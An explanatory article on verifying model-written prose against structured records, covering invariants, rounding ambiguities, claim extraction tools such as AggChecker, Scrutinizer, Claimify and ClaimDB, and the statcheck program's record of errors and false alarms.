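# Checking Model-Written Text Against Structured Source Data

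## Structured fields, invariants and what it means to check a sentence

Language models often write about things that are also recorded as data, such as test runs, invoices, clinical trials, sensor readings and company accounts. These records are made of structured fields, which are named, machine-readable values such as a date, score, count or identifier. To check the prose against a record, software usually turns the fields into invariants, which are conditions that every true text about the record must satisfy. It then flags the sentences that break one.

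Take a small invented case. An evaluation team runs a model called M2 on a set of tasks and stores the result:

| run | date | model | tasks | passed | score | previous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-118 | 2026-03-14 | M2 | 240 | 183 | 0.7625 | 0.71 |

A language model receives the record and writes a summary:

> On 14 March, M2 passed 183 of 240 tasks (76.3%), up about five points, its best result yet, because it planned better.

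A claim is a statement that can be true or false by itself. The sentence contains eight or nine claims. The first seven are the date, the model, the number of tasks, the number passed, the percentage, the rise, and the assertion that M2 never did better. The last clause adds one or two more, depending on whether we count "M2 planned better" and "this caused the result" separately.

### What the fields can test

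The simplest invariant is equality. The 183 in the summary matches the value in the field "passed", and 240 and M2 match their fields too. Dates take slightly more work because software must first convert "14 March" and "2026-03-14" to the same form. The summary also omits the year, so the comparison covers only the day and the month. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes this kind of check for reports on damaged medical devices. The software accepts 03.11.2024 as the same date as 2024-11-03, but flags an identifier that differs from the one in the source, because an identifier has only one correct spelling.

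Membership is a looser test. M2 must appear in the team's list of models, and any run number in the text must belong to a run that exists. *Affinage* (2026), a project in which a language model summarizes what genes do from published papers, flags any paper identifier in the model's text that was absent from the papers the model received. This rule fired most often in the project's audit, on 66 gene records (0.34%).

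Other invariants need arithmetic between fields. Dividing 183 by 240 gives 0.7625, which agrees with the stored score, and multiplying by 100 gives 76.25%. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, apply the same test to the tables in clinical trial reports. For a count n out of N patients, their program recomputes 100n/N and compares it with the printed percentage. How a checker treats the multiplication by 100 is a design choice. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), models write short narratives about healthcare stocks and are told not to do arithmetic, so the checker puts any value equal to an input times 100 into a separate category, "converted".

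The score rose by 0.7625 − 0.71 = 0.0525, or 5.25 percentage points. The difference is positive, so "up" is correct. Checking "about five" also requires someone to decide how far from five the value can be, since no field contains that tolerance. If the model had written "up about five percent", the claim would be wrong, because the score rose by 7.4% relative to 0.71.

The number of tasks passed cannot exceed the total number of tasks, and neither count can be negative. If the record also has one line per task, it must have 240 of those lines. Lu and colleagues' rule for hierarchies of counts is "Child count cannot exceed parent".

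Checking date order requires two dates, and R-118 has only one. "Up" makes sense only if the run that scored 0.71 came earlier, and no field shows when that run took place. If the team stored its date, software could test the order. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists nine similar relations for records of decisions. For example, no piece of evidence may have a later date than the decision, evidence identifiers must be unique, and the record must be created within a set interval after the decision, 24 hours by default. Somebody has to write most of the nine as code because JSON Schema, a common language for describing valid records, cannot compare two dates or express a reference from one part of a document to another.

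### 76.2 or 76.3

The percentage in the summary is harder to check than it looks, and a naive checker gets it wrong. The value 76.25 lies exactly halfway between 76.2 and 76.3, and widely used programs round it differently. Python's rounding function picks the even digit and returns 76.2; the Python developer serhiy.storchaka (2018) quotes this rule from the documentation in reply to a bug report. Ecma International's *Number.prototype.toFixed(fractionDigits)*, a part of the JavaScript specification, requires the larger candidate, 76.3. Excel's worksheet function also gives 76.3, while the function of the same name in Excel's built-in programming language rounds to the even digit, according to Strategic Finance's *Is Excel’s Rounding Skewing Data*. In Python 2.7, the rounding function and the newer text formatting followed different rules, as Dickinson (2013) pointed out in *Document round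 half to even rule for floats*. In its guidance for laboratories, NIST (2019), the US standards institute, offers the even-digit method as one of several options.

So a checker that computes 76.2 and insists on equality will flag a sentence with nothing wrong in it. One remedy is to fix the rounding rule in advance. Another is a tolerance. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built a system in which detectors decide why a sensor reading has gone astray, a language model puts the decision into words, and six mechanical rules admit or reject the wording. Under the rule for numbers, a number x written with d decimals passes if some number a in the record satisfies

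|x − a| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d).

For 76.3, d is 1 and the allowed distance is 0.05, which is exactly the distance to 76.25, so it passes. The checker also accepts 76.2 but rejects 76.4. It accepts "76%" because the allowed distance is 0.5 for a number with no decimals. But the rule compares numbers as they appear in the record, so for R-118 the team would have to supply 76.25 alongside 0.7625. Otherwise the checker would reject 76.3, because no value in the record is close enough.

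### Three verdicts

"Its best result yet" is a claim about every earlier run of M2, but the record contains only one earlier score. This allows a weak test of whether 0.7625 exceeds the previous score of 0.71, which it does. A previous score of 0.78 would have made the claim false. Passing the test doesn't confirm the claim, because an older run might have scored 0.80, which only the other records could show. "Because it planned better" can't be tested because no field describes planning, and even a field that did wouldn't show whether planning was the cause.

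A check therefore classifies a claim as *contradicted* if it breaks an invariant, *consistent* if it satisfies all the invariants that apply to it, and *not reached* if none applies.

| Claim in the summary | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The run was on 14 March | equality with the date field | consistent |
| The model was M2 | equality, membership | consistent |
| 240 tasks, 183 passed | equality, passed ≤ tasks | consistent |
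| 76.3% | 100 × 183/240, with tolerance | consistent |
| Up about five points | score − previous score | consistent |
| Best result yet | score > previous score | consistent, on a weak test |
| M2 planned better, and this was the cause | none | not reached |

The third verdict is easy to neglect because software that reports only violations outputs nothing for either "consistent" or "not reached". The unchecked portion can be large. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a study of dates in legal documents, a second program recomputed deadlines that a language model had extracted. Only 19 of the 45 documents yielded even one field that both the model and the program described.

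### Necessary conditions

An invariant is a necessary condition for a claim to be true, assuming that the field is true and the alignment (the decision about which field, if any, the claim concerns) is right. Under those assumptions, a claim that breaks the invariant must be false, but a claim that satisfies it may still be false. For example, "M2 failed 183 of 240 tasks (76.3%)" has every number of the original summary but is false, and a checker that checks only the numbers will pass it. Klymenko rated 50 explanations that had passed all six rules and judged 46 of them faithful to the evidence. Three of the other four described growing noise in a sensor as a bias, an error that none of the rules covered.

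Both assumptions can be wrong. How far a field can be trusted depends on who or what filled it in. If someone entered 183 in the record when the true count was 188, the check flags a correct sentence and passes one that repeats the mistake. Comparing values with each other may not catch such an error. In *Time as Structure*, two calculations that start from the same misread date agree with each other and are both wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its checker for accounting records verifies presence and cross-references, "not truth", so a record may wrongly label a conclusion "supported" and still conform.

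Alignment fails instead when a sentence could match more than one record. If M2 ran twice on 14 March, the summary might describe either run, and comparing it with the wrong one doesn't show whether it is correct. This ambiguity is normal in the structured data behind company filings. According to *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026), reading a figure there is easier than "choosing among facts the structure makes equally valid".

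The word "invariant" comes from the study of program correctness, as does the caution that a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) recounts Alan Turing's 1949 proposal that programmers write down "definite assertions" for a checker to confirm one at a time. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart, to hold whenever the program passes along it. *Invariant Assertions for Program Proofs* (Ardis, 2005) explains that such assertions stay true whatever values the program's variables take, "hence the name invariant". *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with a running remainder r and quotient q. When the program divides 17 by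 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3, and x = r + y·q holds for each pair of values. Hoare calls this equation together with r < y, which should hold when the program finishes, "a necessary (but not sufficient) condition" for correctness. It doesn't establish that the program ever stops, and a program that set x, q and r to zero would satisfy it for any positive y.

A similar idea in databases is the integrity constraint, a statement that the stored values must satisfy at all times, such as that every order belongs to an existing customer. Codd, who proposed the relational model on which most databases are based, later wrote that he had strongly emphasized integrity since his first paper on the subject, a 1969 IBM research report. "Invariant" means much the same thing when applied to prose, since all the true sentences that anyone could write about R-118 have the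 same relation to the record. But a programmer proves a program invariant once, for all runs, whereas a checker has to test each new text.

### Inside the text and against the record

Some invariants can be checked without the source record. For example, the numbers 183, 240 and 76.3% in the summary must be consistent with each other. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice, whose line items should add up to the total and whose date should precede the due date. Lu and colleagues similarly distinguish checks within one table from checks across tables and listings.

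The two kinds of check reveal different errors. If the model had written "183 of 240 tasks (78.3%)", a reader could detect an error by arithmetic but would need the record to tell whether the count or the percentage was wrong (188 of 240 would give 78.3%). If it had written "193 of 240 tasks (80.4%)", the percentage would match the count, and only a comparison with the field "passed" would expose the error. The second case deserves more attention with language models, since a model that gets a count wrong may well compute the correct percentage from it.

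### Measuring a checker

Precision and recall measure how well a checker works. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of actual positive cases that it finds. Interpreting either one requires knowing which verdict counts as positive.

Lu and colleagues generated ten synthetic packages of cancer trial results, planted 15 errors in each and reworded some of the table labels. Precision here is the share of flagged items that were errors, and recall is the share of errors that were flagged. Code that recognised only the expected labels had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.474. When a language model matched the reworded labels to the expected ones and the same code did the arithmetic, recall rose to 0.993. Biostatisticians who spent between 15 minutes and an hour on a package had a precision of 0.526 and a recall of 0.467. All the planted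 errors were of kinds that the code's rules covered, so the 0.993 measures recall only on errors the rules could have found and is weak evidence about errors in general.

Klymenko's 46 out of 50 is also a precision, but for the verdict "supported". A single rater, who had also built the system, judged 92% of those verdicts correct. Recall can't be calculated from this rating because it covered only explanations that had passed. A checker can do well on precision and badly on recall, or the reverse. For example, a checker that flags only one glaring error in a long report has perfect precision for "error", even if the report contains many other mistakes.

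### Three views

People who build such checks disagree about what should do the comparing. Some favour fixed rules, where program code makes every comparison, as in Klymenko's system, or a language model interprets the wording and code checks the numbers, as in Lu and colleagues' system. Others favour a model judge, a language model that reads the evidence and the text and decides whether each claim is supported. Given logs of the run, a judge could at least try to check a claim such as "because it planned better". Răduță and colleagues, who work for a software vendor, object that a judge shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the text, although their own system includes one. A third group prefers to prevent errors rather than look for them. In their approach, the writing model inserts a reference to the field "passed" and software replaces it with 183, so the model never types the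 number. Many working systems combine methods. Sigloch and Benzmüller use exact comparison for dates, numbers and identifiers and similarity scores for free text, and they report catching 83% of invented values and 72% of invented statements. Supporters of the three approaches disagree about whether the fields are true to begin with, whether a matching value shows that a claim is right, how many of a text's errors the fields could reveal, and what rules add once a capable judge has read the text.

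## How checkable claims are extracted from prose

Software has to list the claims in a text, such as the summary of run R-118, before it can check them one at a time, though a person can list them without much thought. This step is necessary whether the checker uses fixed rules or a model judge. Only systems that bind numbers to their source during writing can skip it.

Claim extraction can turn prose into records in the same format as the source data, into database queries, or into short sentences that make sense without the rest of the text.

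### From text to records

Basketball is a convenient subject because every game produces both a table of statistics and articles about it. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) paired 4,853 professional game reports from RotoWire, a source for fantasy basketball fans, with the games' statistics. Each game has about 628 records, each made up of an entity (a player, team or city), a type (one of 39, such as POINTS) and a value. They wanted to measure how often the text generators of the time got facts wrong, so they turned each generated article back into records and looked these up in the source.

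The program first lists every pair of an entity and a number that occur in the same sentence. For example, one article begins by reporting that the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95, which gives four pairs, each team with each score. A classifier made up of six small neural networks then uses the sentence to predict the type of each pair, or ε if the two are unrelated. It should label ("Miami Heat", 95) as POINTS, giving the record ("Miami Heat", 95, POINTS), and label ("Miami Heat", 103) as ε.

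This correct record would fail a lookup in the table that the paper prints beside the article, because that table gives the Heat 103 points and the Hawks 95. The two team rows must be swapped, since the five Hawks players in the table have 38 rebounds between them but the Hawks' team row lists only 33.

Nobody labelled the training data by hand. The program looked for a source record with the same entity and value and used its type as the label, which leaves some labels open. In the same game, Miami's Rodney McGruder had five assists and five rebounds, so a sentence that pairs McGruder with a five could be about either. Wiseman and colleagues let every matching type count as right. If T(e, m) is the set of types that fit entity e and value m, training minimizes

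L(θ) = − Σ₍e,m₎ log Σ₍t ∈ T(e,m)₎ p(t | e, m; θ),

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. Suppose the classifier gives "assists" a probability of 0.5 and "rebounds" 0.3. McGruder's pair then adds −log 0.8, about 0.22, to the loss, and it would add the same if the two probabilities were 0.1 and 0.7. The true type is a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't show. The classifier has to learn the difference between assists and rebounds from other sentences, where only one of them fits.

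On articles it hadn't seen in training, the classifier was right over 90% of the time and found about 60% of the relations the records supported. The test's reference answers seem to come from the same string matching, so the 60% doesn't measure recall against human annotation.

Relation generation precision is the share of distinct extracted relations that also occur in the source. The best neural generator scored 71% and the worst 47%. Software that filled in a template from the records scored 99%, and RotoWire's writers scored 92%.

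The metric can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that the classifier misread, so its result doesn't show that the writers got 8% of their facts wrong. The template's score suggests that the classifier does best on sentences with a fixed pattern. Human readers may not be much more reliable. When Wiseman and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare sentences from the professional articles with the statistics, the workers counted 2.04 supported and 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence. If those counts were right, about a quarter of the facts would be wrong, which is hard to believe.

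Pairing words within a sentence also fails when the player's name is in one sentence and the number is in the next. In *Text-to-Table*, Wu, Zhang and Li (2021) avoided this by training the language model BART to read the whole article and write out the table of statistics cell by cell. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and counted a cell as correct only if its row and column headings were also correct. The model scored about 83% on RotoWire, and a larger version scored 86% to 87%. Systems that classified pairs scored between 76% and 81% on the same test.

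Generating a table from an article can introduce errors. Rajon Rondo had 18 assists, 7 points and 8 rebounds in one game, but a simpler version of the model left out a column, so the 7 ended up under personal fouls and the 8 under points. A checker that used this table would wrongly flag a correct article as giving Rondo 8 points. In the simpler version, 7.4% of the outputs for players weren't well-formed tables. Wu and colleagues fixed that by forcing every row to have as many cells as the first. They also found that some values have to be inferred. If an article says the Nets led the Wizards 31–14 after the first quarter, then the Wizards scored 14 points in that quarter, an inference that Wu and colleagues described as still difficult for machines.

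### From text to queries

Many true statements about a dataset don't match any value stored in it, because the writer counted, added or averaged something. Software can check such a claim by translating it into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and comparing the result with the number in the text.

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool of this kind, AggChecker, which marks suspicious numbers in a document much as a spell checker marks words. It handles counts, sums, averages, minimums, maximums and percentages over rows that meet simple conditions. The paper defines a claim as correct if the query's result, rounded to any number of significant digits, equals the number in the text. This definition is more lenient than Klymenko's rule for sensor readings. For example, M2's pass rate of 76.25% rounds to 80% at one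 significant digit, so "M2 passed 80% of tasks" would count as correct.

Their main example comes from an article on the news site FiveThirtyEight about suspensions in American football. The author writes that the database contains four earlier lifetime bans, three for repeated substance abuse and one for gambling. In the data, a lifetime ban is marked by "indef" in the "games" column, so the text and the data use different words for it.

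AggChecker begins by listing the parts from which it could build a query, such as COUNT, the name of a column, or the condition category = "gambling", and attaches keywords and synonyms to each. For every number in the text, it collects the words nearby. A word counts for more the closer it is to the number in the grammar of the sentence, and words from the previous sentence, the start of the paragraph and the headlines count for less. A search engine then ranks the query parts by how well they fit these words, and the program combines the best ones into candidate queries. The probability that the claim means query q is

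P(q | S, E) ∝ P(q) · P(S | q) · P(E | q).

S is the set of keyword scores, and E is the set of results from running the candidate queries. P(q) is high if the query resembles those behind the document's other claims, and P(S | q) is high if the query's parts fit the keywords. P(E | q) equals p if the query returns the number in the text and 1 − p if it doesn't, where p is the assumed share of true claims. Jo and colleagues set p to 0.999 after trying several values.

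Estimating P(q) is circular because the program needs to know the document's typical queries to interpret its claims, but can only learn them from the interpreted claims. It starts by treating all query parts as equally common, picks the most likely query for each claim, and counts how often each part occurs in those queries. It then repeats the process with the new frequencies until they stabilize. In the football article, 11 of the 13 claims put a condition on the column "games", so after a few rounds the program treats such a condition as likely even where no nearby word suggests it.

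For the claim that one ban was for gambling, four of the candidates look like this:

| Candidate query | Fit with document | Fit with keywords | Result | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lifetime bans for gambling | 0.057 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.197 |
| Number of suspensions for gambling | 0.137 | 0.012 | 5 | 0.059 |
| Gambling suspensions as a percentage | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.86 | 0.006 |
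| Total games of suspension for substance abuse | 0.011 | 0.006 | 78,398 | 0.002 |

The product of the first two numbers is 3.6 times as large for the second query as for the first. The first query ranks higher only because it returns 1, the number in the text.

Using the result this way is clever but risky. If the author had written that five lifetime bans were for gambling, the second query would have returned 5, and AggChecker would probably have accepted the false claim. Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims from 53 published articles. They wrote the correct queries by hand and found that 12% of the claims, about 47, were wrong. With keywords alone, AggChecker ranked the right query first for only 10.7% of claims. It caught 93.8% of the errors, but only 13.3% of its flags were right, so it raised nearly 290 false alarms. The full version ranked the right query first for 58.4%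 of claims. Of its flags, 36.2% were right and about 60 were false alarms, but it caught only 70.8% of the errors.

Nearly two out of three of AggChecker's flags are wrong, so it isn't much use without a person, and Jo and colleagues designed it to be used with one. Readers can see the query behind a verdict and pick another from a list. In a test, eight people, seven of them computer science students, checked six articles, sometimes with AggChecker and sometimes by writing SQL themselves. They were about six times as fast with the tool, and in 82.6% of cases they chose one of its first five suggestions. They found all the errors with the tool and 30% when writing SQL, although the six articles contained only three errors. Among crowd workers checking a full article, those using AggChecker found 56% of the errors and those using a spreadsheet found none.

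One error that AggChecker found was in the football article, which reports three bans for repeated substance abuse, while the data contain four. The author explained that the data had changed after publication. AggChecker had interpreted the claim correctly, and the claim may well have been true when the author wrote it.

AggChecker's small set of operations is too narrow for many professional reports. Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizer*, worked with the International Energy Agency, whose experts spend months checking an annual report of more than 600 pages. In the 2018 edition, three experts had checked each of 1,539 numerical claims. From their notes Karagiannis and colleagues recovered 413 different formulas, at least half of which occur only once. For example, "global electricity demand grew by 3%" requires

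(a/b)^(1/(y₁ − y₂)) − 1,

where a and b are the demand in years y₁ and y₂.

Scrutinizer has four classifiers, which predict the table, row, columns and formula needed to check a claim. Experts confirm or correct the first three. The program then tries every way of putting the values into the likely formulas, because the classifiers don't predict which value goes with which variable. It shows only the results that roughly match the number in the text, or all of them if none match. In that case it can also suggest a correction, such as 3% for a false claim of 2.5% growth. Some claims have no number to compare. For the claim that one quantity "scarcely grows" after 2025, the program computes 0.012 and an expert decides whether that counts as "scarcely".

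In a test with seven of the agency's experts, those using Scrutinizer checked an average of 23 claims in 20 minutes, compared with 7 for those working by hand. All the wrong verdicts with the tool were false alarms, and a majority vote among any three of its users removed them. But the conditions were favourable, because the claims needed only the ten most common formulas and the classifiers had trained on all the annotated claims, apparently including those in the test. When the classifiers started with no training data in a simulation, their accuracy averaged 47%. If their mistakes were independent, all four classifiers would be right for only about 5% of claims, so the design's heavy reliance on experts makes sense.

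Today a language model can write the SQL directly. In *ClaimDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, each about a single database. The databases had 4.6 million records on average, far too many for a model to read. The models could run up to 20 queries per claim before deciding whether the data supported it, contradicted it or didn't settle it. GPT-5 mini did best, with 82.7% of its verdicts correct, and 17 models scored below 55%. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are mostly small, so the strongest current models probably do better.

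Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the models went wrong in choosing what to query. Writing valid SQL was no longer the main problem. In the two best models, 93% and 99% of queries ran and returned results, and the few failures were as common before right verdicts as before wrong ones.

GPT-5 mini found 95% of the false claims, and 71% of its "contradicted" verdicts were right. AggChecker's precision was 36%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a third of the claims in this test were false, compared with 12% in AggChecker's articles. If GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged claims that weren't false equally often in those articles, its precision would fall to about 40%. The task was also easier in one respect, because another model had written each claim as a separate sentence, so GPT-5 mini didn't have to extract claims from running text.

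Models also sometimes give verdicts on claims that the data can't settle. For example, a database that covers only schools can't show whether most families in a Californian town prefer homeschooling. GPT-5 mini called 22% of such claims supported or contradicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so with 32%. In a check against fields, these claims belong under "not reached". Many of the weaker models declared claims undecidable when the data could have settled them.

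### From text to standalone claims

In the third design, a language model rewrites the text as a list of simple sentences instead of records or queries. A separate checker, often another model, compares each sentence with the evidence. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) made this approach popular. It uses a model to break a text into short "atomic facts" and reports the share that a reference source supports. Later systems, such as SAFE, reused its instructions for splitting sentences and added a step that supplies missing context.

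A model can extract claims about anything when it writes them as prose. It can easily extract "M2 planned better", for example, which fits no record type or query. But because the claim is still prose, a person or program has to decide which field it is about before checking it against that field.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a system that processes each sentence of a text in three stages, using the neighbouring sentences as context at each stage. *Selection* checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that can't be verified. *Disambiguation* checks for words or structures with more than one meaning. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that it advanced both fields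 at both companies or one field at each. If the context shows that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, the model rewrites the sentence to match each company with its field. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if other parts of it are clear. *Decomposition* splits what remains into separate claims and puts any words added from the context in square brackets, so that a reader can see what the author didn't write.

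Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft's chatbot. They ran every method with GPT-4o and evaluated the results with three tests.

Entailment means that if the source text is true, the claim must be true. Claimify's claims passed this test 99.0% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a system called VeriScore, 96.6% for SAFE and 89.1% for a fourth system, DnD. GPT-4o also graded these claims. When Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims themselves, they disagreed with GPT-4o on five, or 6%. That disagreement rate is larger than the 2.4-point gap between Claimify and SAFE, but the 9.9-point gap between Claimify and DnD is large enough to take seriously.

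A method can also get a high entailment score by extracting little, so the second test, coverage, measures how much of the verifiable content the claims include. For a sentence about the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes, good claims include both numbers and leave out "iconic". Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable elements, so about one in eight never reached the checking stage. VeriScore, which had a slightly higher entailment score, covered only 56.1%. DnD covered 92.2% but also turned most of the unverifiable elements into claims.

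The third test, decontextualization, is whether a claim keeps enough of its context. Suppose John Smith argues for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor writes "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker may find that Smith opposes the regulation of healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence was true. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The added context changed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims with Google's search and 12.5% with Bing's. The other extractors did slightly worse, at 11.9% to 13.5%. A broader measure also counts a claim as a failure if the evidence for the short version doesn't support the full one. By that measure, about 80% of Claimify's claims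 were satisfactory, compared with 78% to 79% of the others'.

These figures come from general answers and web searches, so they are only a rough guide to text about structured records, where missing context could do more harm. For example, without a date, the claim "M2 passed 183 tasks" matches any run in which M2 passed that many.

Metropolitansky and Larson chose not to score how finely an extractor splits claims. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains two claims, but an extractor could also produce "at least one state has a ban" and "California exists", and there is no natural place to stop. In the entailment test, DnD extracted 27,717 claims and VeriScore extracted 7,420. Any figure like "95% of claims are supported" therefore depends on the extractor as well as the text. So does claim coverage, the share of claims to which some invariant applies.

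### From a misread sentence to a wrong verdict

An extraction error can make a checker flag a true sentence or pass a false one. Suppose that a second model, M1, also ran on 14 March and passed 171 of the 240 tasks, after passing 165 a week earlier. The summary contains this true sentence:

> On 14 March, M2 passed 183 of 240 tasks and M1 passed only 171.

The table shows what happens if one step fails, first with this sentence and then with a false version of it.

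| Step | What goes wrong | Verdict on the true sentence | False version that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The extractor takes "only 171" for an opinion and drops it | No verdict on M1 | "M1 passed only 111" |
| Pairing | 183 goes to M1 and 171 to M2 | Two false alarms | "M2 passed 171 and M1 passed 183" |
| Context | The claim about M1 loses its date and the checker uses the earlier run | False alarm, 171 against 165 | "M1 passed only 165" |
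| Choice of field | The checker compares "passed" with the number of tasks | False alarm, 171 against 240 | "M1 passed all 240" |
| Preference for a match | The checker accepts any field that contains the number | Correct | "M1 passed 183" |

Misreading a claim during extraction can hide an error or cause a false alarm, whereas dropping the claim can only hide an error. Preferring interpretations whose values match the source data reduces false alarms but misses more errors, as happened when AggChecker began to take query results into account.

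Misreadings also matter more when the writer makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an extractor misreads 8% of claims, roughly what the score of RotoWire's writers would imply if they made no mistakes, and that every misreading leads to a mismatch. If a weak generator writes 1,000 claims and gets 290 wrong, the checker flags all 290 errors and raises 57 false alarms, so five out of six flags are right. If a better model gets only 20 wrong, the same extractor leads to 78 false alarms, and only one flag in five is right. An extractor that was good enough for the generators of 2017 could therefore be of little use for a model that seldom makes mistakes.

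Extraction also limits recall. If errors are spread evenly over the text, a checker whose extractor finds 60% of the relations can catch at most about 60% of the errors, however good its rules are. An even spread is doubtful, though, because Claimify drops sentences with unresolved ambiguity, and a writer who is vague about which run a number belongs to may well have got the number wrong too. It helps to log dropped sentences separately from claims that no field covers. Both end up as "not reached", but a better extractor could recover only the dropped sentences, while checking the other claims would require more fields.

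## The case for fixed rules

Supporters of fixed rules want ordinary program code to compare the list of claims with the data. Code that divides 183 by 240 for run R-118 gives the same verdict every time and takes almost no computing power, and anyone who doubts the verdict can read the rule and dispute it. Code is also unlikely to repeat a mistake made by the model that wrote the text. A misleading column heading may lead a second language model to make the same mistake as the first, but it doesn't affect a division once a programmer has chosen the right fields.

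The longest record of such checking comes from text written by people. Since 2015, psychologists have used the program statcheck to find numerical errors in research papers. Nuijten (2018), one of its developers, describes it in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* as a quick first pass that flags possible problems within seconds. Critics have examined statcheck closely, so its failures are unusually well documented.

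### How statcheck works

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as a string such as "t(28) = 2.2, p < .05". The test statistic (t = 2.2) measures how far the data depart from what one would expect if there were no effect. The degrees of freedom (28) depend on the sample size. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least this large if there were no effect, and by convention a result is "significant" if p is below .05. Because the test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, software can check the string without the experiment's data.

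*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that checks reported p-values. The program converts an article to plain text and searches it for results in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA). It then recomputes each p-value, by default as a two-tailed test, which counts departures in both directions, and compares it with the printed one. Any mismatch is called an inconsistency, or a "gross" inconsistency if one value is significant and the other isn't. When Nuijten and colleagues recalculated the values in both Excel and the statistics language R, the results agreed to ten decimal places.

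The package manual, Nuijten's *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values*, gives three examples:

| Printed result | Recomputed p | Range allowing for rounding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(28) = 0.2, p = .84 | .843 | .804 to .882 | consistent |
| F(2, 28) = 4.2, p = .01 | .025 | .024 to .026 | inconsistent |
| z = 1.23, p = .03 | .219 | .217 to .221 | grossly inconsistent |

The second is easy to verify by hand. For an F test with 2 and ν degrees of freedom,

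p = (1 + 2F/ν)^(−ν/2),

so F(2, 28) = 4.2 gives 1.3^(−14), or .025. The result is still significant, but the printed .01 is wrong, or else another number is. An F of 5.4 would give .01, for example, and the program has no way to tell which number the author mistyped. In the third example, the probability of a z above 1.23 is .109, and doubling it for a two-tailed test gives .219. This is far from significant, and so is .109.

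The ranges are necessary because the test statistic is rounded. A printed t of 0.2 can stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Rounding matters most near the significance threshold. For "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", the recomputed p-value is .055, which looks like a gross inconsistency. But an unrounded t of 2.05 would give .0498, so the program accepts the result. The allowance also lets errors through, since any printed p-value from .80 to .88 would pass for the t of 0.2.

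A result can also pass the check while the sentence around it is wrong. Statcheck's online manual gives the example "We found a significant difference, t(99) = 1.95, p = .05." The recomputed p-value is .054, which matches the reported .05 after rounding but isn't significant at the .05 level.

### Errors in half the papers

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on eight psychology journals and extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles. Of the articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained a gross one, which may have changed a conclusion. Of the p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common in results reported as significant (1.56%) than in the others (0.97%).

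Peer reviewers had let all of this through, and recomputing a quarter of a million p-values by hand was impractical, which is a good argument for rules. But the percentages are only as accurate as the program's flags. In 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand, the program flagged 7.2% of the results it could read as inconsistent, while the human checkers had found errors in 4.3% of all the results. About half of the difference came from results printed as "p = .000", which the program counts as errors because a p-value is never exactly zero. Most of the rest came from corrected p-values, which were soon disputed publicly.

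### Corrected p-values

In 2016 a project by Chris Hartgerink, one of the survey's coauthors, posted the program's reports on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers. One report listed 18 possible errors in a paper by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, found that four were real and 14 were false alarms. For a second paper, he found one real error and 16 false alarms.

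Both papers had corrected their p-values. When an experiment measures the same people several times, the standard F test can make results look more significant than they are. The Greenhouse–Geisser and Huynh–Feldt corrections multiply the degrees of freedom by a number ε between zero and one, which leaves F unchanged and raises p. According to Schmidt, authors usually print the corrected p-value next to the original degrees of freedom.

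Suppose ε is 0.5 for the manual's F(2, 28) = 4.2. The correct p-value is then that of F(1, 14) = 4.2, which is .060. If an author follows the custom and prints "F(2, 28) = 4.2, p = .060", the program computes .025 and reports a gross inconsistency. It would accept the incorrect value of .025 from an author who forgot the correction.

The German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) demanded the removal of any post that proved to be a false alarm and warned that a public flag does immediate damage. In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) answered that they had stated the program's limits in print and knew of no diagnostic tool that was 100% accurate.

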